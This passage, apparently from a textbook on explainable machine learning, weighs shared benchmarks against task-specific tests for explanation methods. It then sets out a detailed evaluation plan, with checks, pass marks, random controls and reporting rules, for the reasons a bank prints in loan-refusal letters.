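Researchers who want faster progress often wish for an equivalent of ImageNet, the labelled photographs that let computer-vision researchers compare their systems on the same task. Moshkovitz and colleagues list such a benchmark among the field's open problems. It would make results comparable and stop researchers from choosing whichever metric favours their own method.

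Yet the same paper rejects a single universal benchmark for tests with people, because tasks and users differ too much. The two positions are compatible if a benchmark covers only one task. Researchers who work on refusal letters could all use the same applications, model and pass marks, while those who work on tumour images use something else.

Sokol and Vogt are more sceptical and think a single formula is unlikely to work, because explanation systems combine software, displays and human communication. They would first test these parts separately, using calculations for the algorithm that produces the numbers and user studies for how a screen presents them. They would then test the whole system in its intended setting. Over time, researchers could build a library of tested parts for others to reuse.

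This would save work, because a bank could change its charts without retesting its attribution method. It is less clear how far the results would carry over. Sokol and Vogt suggest that new counterfactual algorithms would need no further tests with people, because earlier studies have tested that type of explanation thoroughly. They also warn that findings from user studies tend not to hold in other settings. If so, a bank can reuse the calculations but should still test its letters on its own kind of reader.

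A shared benchmark also builds in somebody's definition of importance, which is partly why gradients did so well on the benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. A task-specific test does too, but the people who choose it know what the explanation is for. It makes sense to share procedures for running and reporting tests, including the controls, across all tasks, but data and pass marks only within a task.

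### An evaluation plan for the loan model

A team can test its own explanations properly without an agreed framework. The following plan is for a bank that wants to print two reasons in each refusal letter. It keeps the baseline of zeros for simplicity, although in practice the bank should compare the applicant with someone near the approval threshold.

The claim is that each attribution is how much the score falls when the bank resets that feature alone to the baseline, and that resetting any other pair of features would not lower the score more than resetting the two printed as reasons.

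**Audience.** A refused applicant, who will look for an error to dispute or a debt to pay down.

**Sample.** 200 refused applications, drawn at random before anyone sees an explanation.

**Checks.** Before starting, the team writes down the pass marks and the date. It then runs the checks in the order below. In each of the first four, at least 190 of the 200 applications have to meet the mark in the table.

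| Check | Pass mark | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the explanation with ten random seeds | The two reasons never change | Pass | Pass |
| Confirm that changing income leaves the score alone, then look at its attribution | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | Pass | Fail |
| Reset each feature alone | Every forecast is within 0.1 of the real change | Pass | Fail |
| Reset every pair of features | No pair lowers the score more than the two reasons | Pass | Fail |
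| Compare with rankings that officers wrote beforehand | None; the team investigates each mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Test the letters on readers | Readers find more errors than with a placebo | To be tested | Not tested |

The checks on the model come first because they take little effort, and an explanation that fails them should never reach a reader. A randomization test would add little here, since resetting features tests the numbers directly. The check on pairs covers features that interact, and would have caught the omission of the credit-use figure from the earlier letter.

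For the last check, the bank recruits people to play refused applicants and gives each a fictional file with one wrong entry. Half receive letters with the real reasons and half with B's reasons. The bank counts how many people in each group dispute the wrong entry, and the explanation passes if the 95% range for the difference between the groups lies above zero. Detecting an increase from 30% to 45% in the share who dispute the entry would take about 160 people per group.

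**Random control.** The team also shuffles each applicant's attributions and runs the shuffled lists through the same checks. In the check on pairs, shuffling four features gives the right two by chance for one applicant in six, or about 33 of the 200. If the shuffled lists do much better than that, the check is too easy or the software has a bug.

**Conflicts.** The team also decides in advance what to do when the checks disagree:

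- If officers object to an explanation that has passed the checks on the model, the explanation stays. The team investigates the model and the officers' beliefs instead. For Explanation A, this means asking whether the postcode belongs in the model at all.
- If the forecasts for single features fail but the check on pairs passes, the features probably interact. The bank should then stop presenting the reasons as separate amounts and tell the applicant that they count together.
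- If an explanation is faithful but readers don't benefit, the team changes the wording or layout and leaves the numbers alone.
- If readers benefit from an explanation that fails the checks on the model, the bank doesn't send it, because the law requires the real reasons.

The team reports the model version, the explanation method with all its settings, the baseline, and how it drew the sample. It lists every check it ran, including the failures, with the pass marks and the results of the random control. It records any changes to the plan and the reasons for them. If all 200 applications pass a check, the team can add that the true failure rate among similar applications is probably below 1.5%. The team should rerun the checks whenever the bank retrains the model.
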